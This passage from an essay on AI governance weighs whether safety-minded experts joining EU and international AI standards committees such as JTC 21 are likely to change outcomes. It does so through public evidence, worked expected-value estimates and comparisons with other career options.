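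Nobody has published a list of who argued for the decision. ETUC names no advocates, and SaferAI, the AI Standards Lab and ANEC do not claim it in their accounts of their achievements. Safety-minded delegates may have supported it, but there is no public evidence that their support was decisive.

The European Commission is a plausible influence, although it did not simply favour separate standards. In slides from December, the European Commission (2023) told SC 42 that it wanted international standards to be as close as possible to the AI Act, because this would save companies money. It was also taking part in both SC 42 and JTC 21 to explain the Act's requirements. But its research centre had found that existing international standards addressed the wrong kind of risk, and if the Commission could not get a suitable text from SC 42, it had good reason to want one from JTC 21.

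The committee was also moving in this direction before the decision was reported. CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*, a February 2024 presentation, already had a slide of homegrown standards. That April, the working group on risk management met in Berlin and nearly agreed on a table of contents, with requirements derived from Article 9 of the Act. The decision may therefore have confirmed a choice that the drafters had largely made. An expert who argued for it that summer could have seen the result they wanted without having influenced it.

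It is also unclear how much delay the decision caused. JTC 21 is developing a standard on AI logging jointly with SC 42, and that draft was in public enquiry by December 2025, about five months before the risk management draft. But logging is a narrower subject, and both drafts missed the Commission's deadline. Joint work on risk management might have been faster, or the members might have spent the time arguing about the definition of risk.

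### Why so little can be traced

The best evidence for a participant's claim to have changed a standard would be a dated proposal, the drafts from before and after it, and the working group's written decision. The committees keep such records, but outsiders can't see most of them because of confidentiality rules. The complaint that the European Ombudsman investigated was partly about access to the minutes of Working Group 2, which writes the risk and quality management standards. Those minutes might have shown who resisted a clause and who defended it.

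Secrecy can hide successes as well as failures, because a delegate who persuaded the group to keep a test may be unable to describe the argument in public. So a vague claim from SaferAI or ANEC is weak evidence of influence, but its vagueness isn't evidence that they had none.

Most of the claims also come from people who benefit from making them. Organisations describe their achievements to attract staff, members or grants, which gives them a reason to claim "leadership" rather than report how many of their comments the group accepted. People who gave up have much less reason to write about it, and without a public membership list, outsiders can't count how many safety-minded experts joined, achieved nothing and left. The known cases are therefore probably more successful than average.

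Even full access to the records would not always show who was responsible for a change. Participants from more than 20 countries "collectively agree" on the content, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. Suppose a safety researcher proposes a clause on using an outside tester, a consumer expert supports it, a company lawyer rewrites it and a Commission official warns that the Commission won't cite the standard without it. All four could truthfully say they helped get the clause adopted. The records would show the order of events, but not whether the official's warning alone would have been enough.

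It is too early to expect much evidence at the top of the ladder, because the Commission has only just cited EN 18286 and the duties that the standard supports do not apply yet. Publishing a standard may not change much by itself. Julia Lane, who wrote a NIST-commissioned report on evaluating AI standards, warned in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* that asking for standards produces plenty of them, "but that doesn't mean they'll be adopted".

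Participants could make their claims easier to check by publishing their proposals before submitting them, as the AI Standards Lab did with its catalogue. The Lab put the entries in the public domain, which makes them easier to use but lets a committee copy them without giving the credit that would prove the Lab's influence. Readers can still compare the catalogue with JTC 21's eventual checklist. If whole sentences match, the Lab will have much better evidence that a committee accepted its text than any safety organisation has now.

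## What one more safety-minded delegate adds

The reported results are too limited to show what one more delegate would achieve, so anyone deciding whether to join a committee has to estimate it. Most of the inputs are guesses, but breaking the estimate into parts shows which guesses matter most.

### A worked estimate

Consider a researcher who wants to get one clause into a standard, such as a rule that people outside the company must test a model before its release. The chance that the researcher's work leads a developer to follow the clause is roughly:

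chance of becoming an active drafter × change in the chance that the committee adopts the clause × chance that it takes effect in time × chance that a relevant developer follows it

With invented numbers, this might be:

0.5 × (0.30 − 0.15) × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.009

Here the researcher has a 50% chance of becoming one of the people who write the text. If they do, the clause's chance of adoption rises from 15% to 30%. There is a 60% chance that the standard comes into use while the systems it covers still matter, and a 20% chance that a developer whose models could do serious harm then follows the clause. Together, these estimates give a 0.9% chance, or about one in 110, that the researcher's participation leads to such a developer following the clause.

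Counting the full 30%, without the subtraction, would double the estimate to 0.018, because it would credit the delegate with a clause that the committee might have adopted anyway.

A delegate can work on several clauses, and ten clauses with these odds give an expected 0.09 successes. But if all ten are in one standard, they depend on the same person becoming a drafter, the standard arriving in time, and the same developer adopting it. The chance of at least one success is then only about 5%.

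### Which assumption decides the answer

Doubling any of the factors doubles the result, so the most important factor is the one with the widest range of plausible values. This table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| Factor | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming an active drafter | 0.2 | 0.0036 | 0.9 | 0.0162 |
| Change in the chance of adoption | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.40 | 0.024 |
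| Taking effect in time | 0.3 | 0.0045 | 0.9 | 0.0135 |
| A relevant developer following it | 0.02 | 0.0009 | 0.8 | 0.036 |

The developer's response has the widest range because it depends on the developer. A company that sells hiring software in Europe has a strong legal reason to follow a harmonised standard, so 0.8 is plausible. A frontier developer currently has no such reason, and the figure for a demanding clause could easily be 0.02.

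The change in the chance of adoption comes next. Timing matters less than critics of the committees might expect, at least if the standard is eventually published.

The chance of success would be about one in 40,000 if all four factors took their low values and about one in four if they all took their high values. This range is too wide to show whether standards work in general is worthwhile, but it can help experts choose between committees.

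The value of success also depends on how much the clause lowers risk. Suppose a limit on missed emergency calls would save 20 lives if developers followed it. With a 0.8 chance that they do, the delegate's chance of success is 0.036, so the work would save about 0.7 lives on average. Now suppose a clause on frontier models would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 10,000. The clause would save 100 lives on average, and with a 0.009 chance of success, the delegate's work would save 0.9. If the clause cut the chance of disaster by only one in a million, the work would save less than a hundredth of a life.

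People who disagree about how likely such disasters are will therefore disagree about the value of a committee seat, even if they agree about everything that happens in the committee. A clause that describes what developers already do is worth almost nothing on either view, even though nearly all developers will follow it.

### Who is already there

JTC 21 is the best-documented committee. Its February 2024 plenary in Dublin drew over 80 experts, according to NSAI's *Ireland hosts plenary sessions on standards development in AI*. ETUC reported that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen.

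CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports more than 300 experts at the May 2025 plenary, while CEN and CENELEC's *AI and Standards* reports more than 100 delegates. CADE may have counted all the committee's members, not only those who attended. By either count, far fewer people write the text, and one national officer estimates at most five.

An EU programme that pays experts to take part in standards work gives a rough check on the 0.5 chance of becoming a drafter. According to StandICT.eu's *Open Call 2*, the programme received 143 applications in early 2026 and funded 78, 34 of them for AI. About a quarter of the funded experts chaired or convened a group, and another 21 were project leaders, editors or authors, so slightly more than half had some control over a text or a meeting. A newcomer's chance is probably lower, because reviewers had selected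 these people and many already held such roles when they applied. Most of the experts Galvagna interviewed in 2023 thought the barriers to meaningful participation by civil society were prohibitive, partly because of the time it takes.

Money is a large part of the problem. The 78 fellowships averaged about €8,700, enough for 22 days of work at €400 a day. Between 2023 and 2025, the programme's previous round funded 342 of 961 applications, mostly for six months. StandICT.eu counts 243 contributions to new standards and 84 to revisions from that round, or roughly one per fellowship. A contribution does not have to be a clause that a committee accepted.

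The EU's grants to organisations such as ANEC and ETUC are much larger, but they do not always fund work on AI. The European Commission also gives an average of €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards and €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS. ECOS receives more than twice as much as ETUC but seems only to monitor the AI standards.

In slides included in CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), ETUC reports that the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff oversee its standards work and that about 14 to 17 experts sit on committees for products ranging from face masks to wind turbines. Before joining a committee, ETUC asks whether it can afford to stay for several years. It calls the system "pay to play" because companies can recover the cost of taking part by selling products that comply, while non-profits need someone to fund them.

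Nobody has published a count of delegates who work mainly on severe AI risk. Of the non-profits that ETUC named as attending the Copenhagen plenary, only SaferAI focuses on that risk, and its staff attended in national delegations. Others may have come without ETUC naming them, but even ten such people would have been only 5% of those registered.

### Would someone similar have come?

SaferAI has advertised for a full-time researcher to draft standards and argue for precise wording in committees, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Standards Researcher*. Whoever gets a job like this should compare their impact with what the runner-up would have achieved in the role. If the runner-up would have raised the clause's chance of adoption to 27%, the successful applicant adds only three percentage points, and the estimate falls from 0.009 to 0.0018. The runner-up is free to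 do other useful work, which offsets some of that reduction.

A donor who pays for an extra post can count the full 15 points if nobody else would have funded it. A researcher who joins a national committee unprompted can too, since they probably aren't taking anyone's place. A seat can therefore be worth funding even when it is a poor reason for a strong candidate to leave another job.

Officials can also make a delegate's work redundant. At the Copenhagen plenary, the European Commission confirmed that it would assess every requested standard both before the public enquiry and at the end. It had already reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and listed so many improvements that the drafting team started a comprehensive rewrite. A delegate who spends a year fighting a vague clause changes little if the Commission would have rejected it anyway. Delegates add more on points where the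 Act gives the Commission no clear grounds to object, such as how skilled the testers must be.

Further delegates will usually add less than the first. Suppose a clause has a 15% chance of being adopted without any safety-minded delegates, and can never have more than a 50% chance because some companies will always oppose it. The first delegate raises the chance to 30%, which closes three-sevenths of the gap between 15% and 50%. If each later delegate closes the same share of the remaining gap, the second adds about nine percentage points, the third five and the fourth three.

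This pattern can fail when the delegates come from different countries. A working group may dismiss an objection as one person's pet issue, but take it seriously once experts from three national bodies share it. National bodies also hold the votes, and ETUC complains that it lacks 34 experts, one for each member of CEN and CENELEC. A second safety-minded delegate in Paris may add much less than the first in Warsaw or Lisbon.

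### Scarce skills and holding the pen

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, seems to have too many people but still lack technical expertise. Its secretariat listed the large number of experts new to drafting among its "issues to navigate" in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, who convenes the committee's cybersecurity group, has said that the varied mix of experts and knowledge makes the work very difficult. Yet Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, and in December 2025 the group writing the standard on datasets was asking for more contributions.

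These complaints are compatible. A delegate who can only say that a clause should be stronger lengthens the discussion, but one who has run the relevant test can say how many cases it needs, what it costs and how companies might cheat. That experience helps make the clause better and easier to finish, which improves two factors in the estimate, and it also makes the delegate harder to replace.

An editor or project leader has a different advantage, because they write the draft. Most sentences in a long draft attract little attention, and members have to make an effort to change existing text. If the editor writes "the testers shall not report to the manager responsible for the release", a tired working group may well leave it alone. If a delegate proposed the same words as an amendment, someone would have to find time to consider them.

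The schedule presented in Copenhagen put strict limits on how long groups may spend resolving comments, so the editor's first wording is more likely to remain. For small but useful details, an editor might have a 0.9 chance of drafting them and raise the chance of adoption by 40 points, which gives 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.043, nearly five times the original estimate. The editor's advantage is much smaller for a contested limit on risk.

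A delegate could also spend two years earning an editor's role and lose it just before the draft is finished. When the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC gave the most delayed drafts to a small group in October 2025, the leaders of several AI standards protested that this broke the organisations' own rules, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025).

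### How a delegate could make things worse

A safety expert's presence can do harm by making weak text look respectable. The formula so far leaves this out because it assumes that a delegate's worst result is zero. When CEN-CENELEC announced the small drafting group, it defended JTC 21's record by pointing to the wide range of participants, including NGOs. A committee could defend a poor standard the same way, and companies could then cite that standard to defend themselves in court.

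Even a small effect of this kind matters, because companies follow weak text more readily. Suppose the presence of a safety organisation raises a weak standard's chance of getting through unchanged by two percentage points. The delegate only has to attend to have this effect, so the estimate leaves out the chance of becoming a drafter. With the same 60% chance of arriving in time and an 80% chance that a developer follows the standard, the chance of causing harm this way is 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.0096, slightly more than the 0.009 chance of a good clause. If the harm from the weak standard equalled the benefit of the good clause, attending would do slightly more harm than good on average.

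Two points may be too much for one person. A delegate with little influence on the text probably has little influence on its reputation either, and confidentiality rules make it hard to advertise who took part. The danger is greater for a well-known organisation than for an individual.

Delegates can also do damage by being wrong or tiresome. A test that looked sensible in 2026 could measure the wrong thing by 2028, and companies would have to keep running it until the next revision. If an expert raises human extinction in a meeting about exam-marking software, colleagues may stop listening to them and to the next safety researcher who joins. And if a delegate's amendments delay a decent standard by three months, the people it would protect have to wait that much longer.

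Confidentiality limits what delegates who leave in protest can say about their reasons. ANEC, ETUC and the other two EU-funded organisations can attach a formal opinion to a draft, which voters see during the ballot. ETUC seldom uses this right and says it has "limited teeth". A safety organisation outside that group doesn't have this right and must persuade a national body to object. It would be sensible for delegates to decide before they join which missing requirements would make them withdraw their support.

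### The same years spent elsewhere

Even a positive estimate doesn't justify the work if the same person could do more good in another job. *Technical governance*, a career review from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, rates jobs that apply technical knowledge to AI policy as "Recommended". It reports that technical skills are scarce in this field and that there are far more open roles than qualified people, though pay is lower than in industry. It suggests working for auditing organisations, think tanks, AI companies or government bodies such as NIST.

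The review does not rate standards committees separately. It is decent evidence that technical people are useful in governance, but it supports the alternatives at least as strongly as it supports joining a committee.

Developers can adopt the results of technical research without waiting for a committee. If a developer again has a 20% chance of using the result, a research project would match 0.009 with only a 4.5% chance of producing a method that nobody else would have produced in time. If the lack of an official standard halved the developer's chance to 10%, the project would need a 9% chance. A good researcher could plausibly beat either figure, although many projects produce nothing that a developer can use.

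Committees also depend on this research. The forum discussion of *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* (TAI is transformative AI) includes the point that good standards first require a lot of work on measurement. Someone who can invent a test for loss of control should probably do that before trying to standardise it, while someone better at explaining and negotiating over an existing test may do more good in the committee.

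Government evaluation avoids the weakest factor in the estimate, because officials can deal directly with the developers that matter. Another job advertisement, SaferAI's *Research Scientist*, describes work under an EU contract to model chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and brief the AI Office, a regulator that can already question frontier developers. Officials may still ignore a good evaluation, but it does not need the agreement of 20 countries first.

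Some government jobs also include standards work. In August 2026 the US Department of Commerce was recruiting someone to lead its engagement on AI standards, with a basic salary of $121,785 to $187,093, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's listing *AI Standards Coordinator, Interdisciplinary*. That person might influence several committees without drafting standards for any of them.

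For someone worried about frontier models, drafting the EU's code of practice was probably a better use of 2024 and 2025 than joining JTC 21. The drafters finished within a year, and most leading Western developers signed. Even if a contributor changed a clause's chance by only five percentage points, the formula might give 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.018, twice the original estimate. But that opportunity has passed for now. Pour Demain Europe, a policy organisation, was hiring in August 2026 because it saw AI governance moving from drafting to enforcement and implementation.

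Cost matters as well as the chance of success. If a full-time delegate costs €100,000 a year for two years and has an estimated 0.009 chance of success, each success costs about €22 million. A researcher who spends a tenth of their time on the committee costs €20,000 over the same period, so with half the chance of success, each success would cost about €4.4 million. Part-time work is better value unless it cuts the chance by more than nine-tenths. That could happen, since ETUC says only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. The comparison also ignores the limited number of skilled people, who may care more about what they achieve in two years than about the cost per success.

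### The best and worst cases

The estimate looks highest for someone who has tested frontier models, joins a project before its structure is settled and has a good chance of becoming an editor. The American project on frontier AI, INCITS 594202x, could suit them. A 0.7 chance of drafting, a 20-percentage-point change in the chance of adoption, a 0.6 chance of arriving in time and a 0.4 chance that a leading developer follows the text multiply to about 0.034, or one in 30. Those inputs are optimistic, and the last one depends on companies accepting more than they do now.

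SC 42's work on benchmarks and red teaming is also promising for this kind of expert. Auditing specialists could do well working on rules for outside evaluators, because writing those rules takes knowledge that few AI researchers have.

Security engineers may have a better option outside the official committees. An organisation called Security Level 5 has advertised a job, paying $200,000 to $240,000 a year, leading work on a standard for protecting AI data centres from hostile states, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *SL5 Standards Lead*. The natural users of such a standard are the few companies that train frontier models, and its drafters do not need national bodies to vote on it. But the companies could ignore it, since no law refers to it.

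The value of joining JTC 21 depends on which harms the expert wants to prevent. A specialist in bias testing who helps with the second version of a standard might have a 0.6 chance of drafting a clause and raise its chance of adoption by 15 percentage points. If there is also a 0.6 chance that the clause arrives in time and a 0.8 chance that developers follow it, the overall chance of success is about 0.043. That is higher than in the frontier case, but each success would prevent unfair decisions rather than a catastrophe.

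The worst case is a generalist who joins JTC 21 now, hoping to reduce catastrophic risk from frontier models. The first drafts are nearly settled, the Commission's request does not cover those models, and the committee already has plenty of newcomers. Inputs of 0.2, 0.02, 0.6 and 0.02 give about one chance in 20,000. This person could instead comment on drafts during a public enquiry, or help the AI Standards Lab, which the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists as taking remote volunteers. Either would take some evenings rather than two years.
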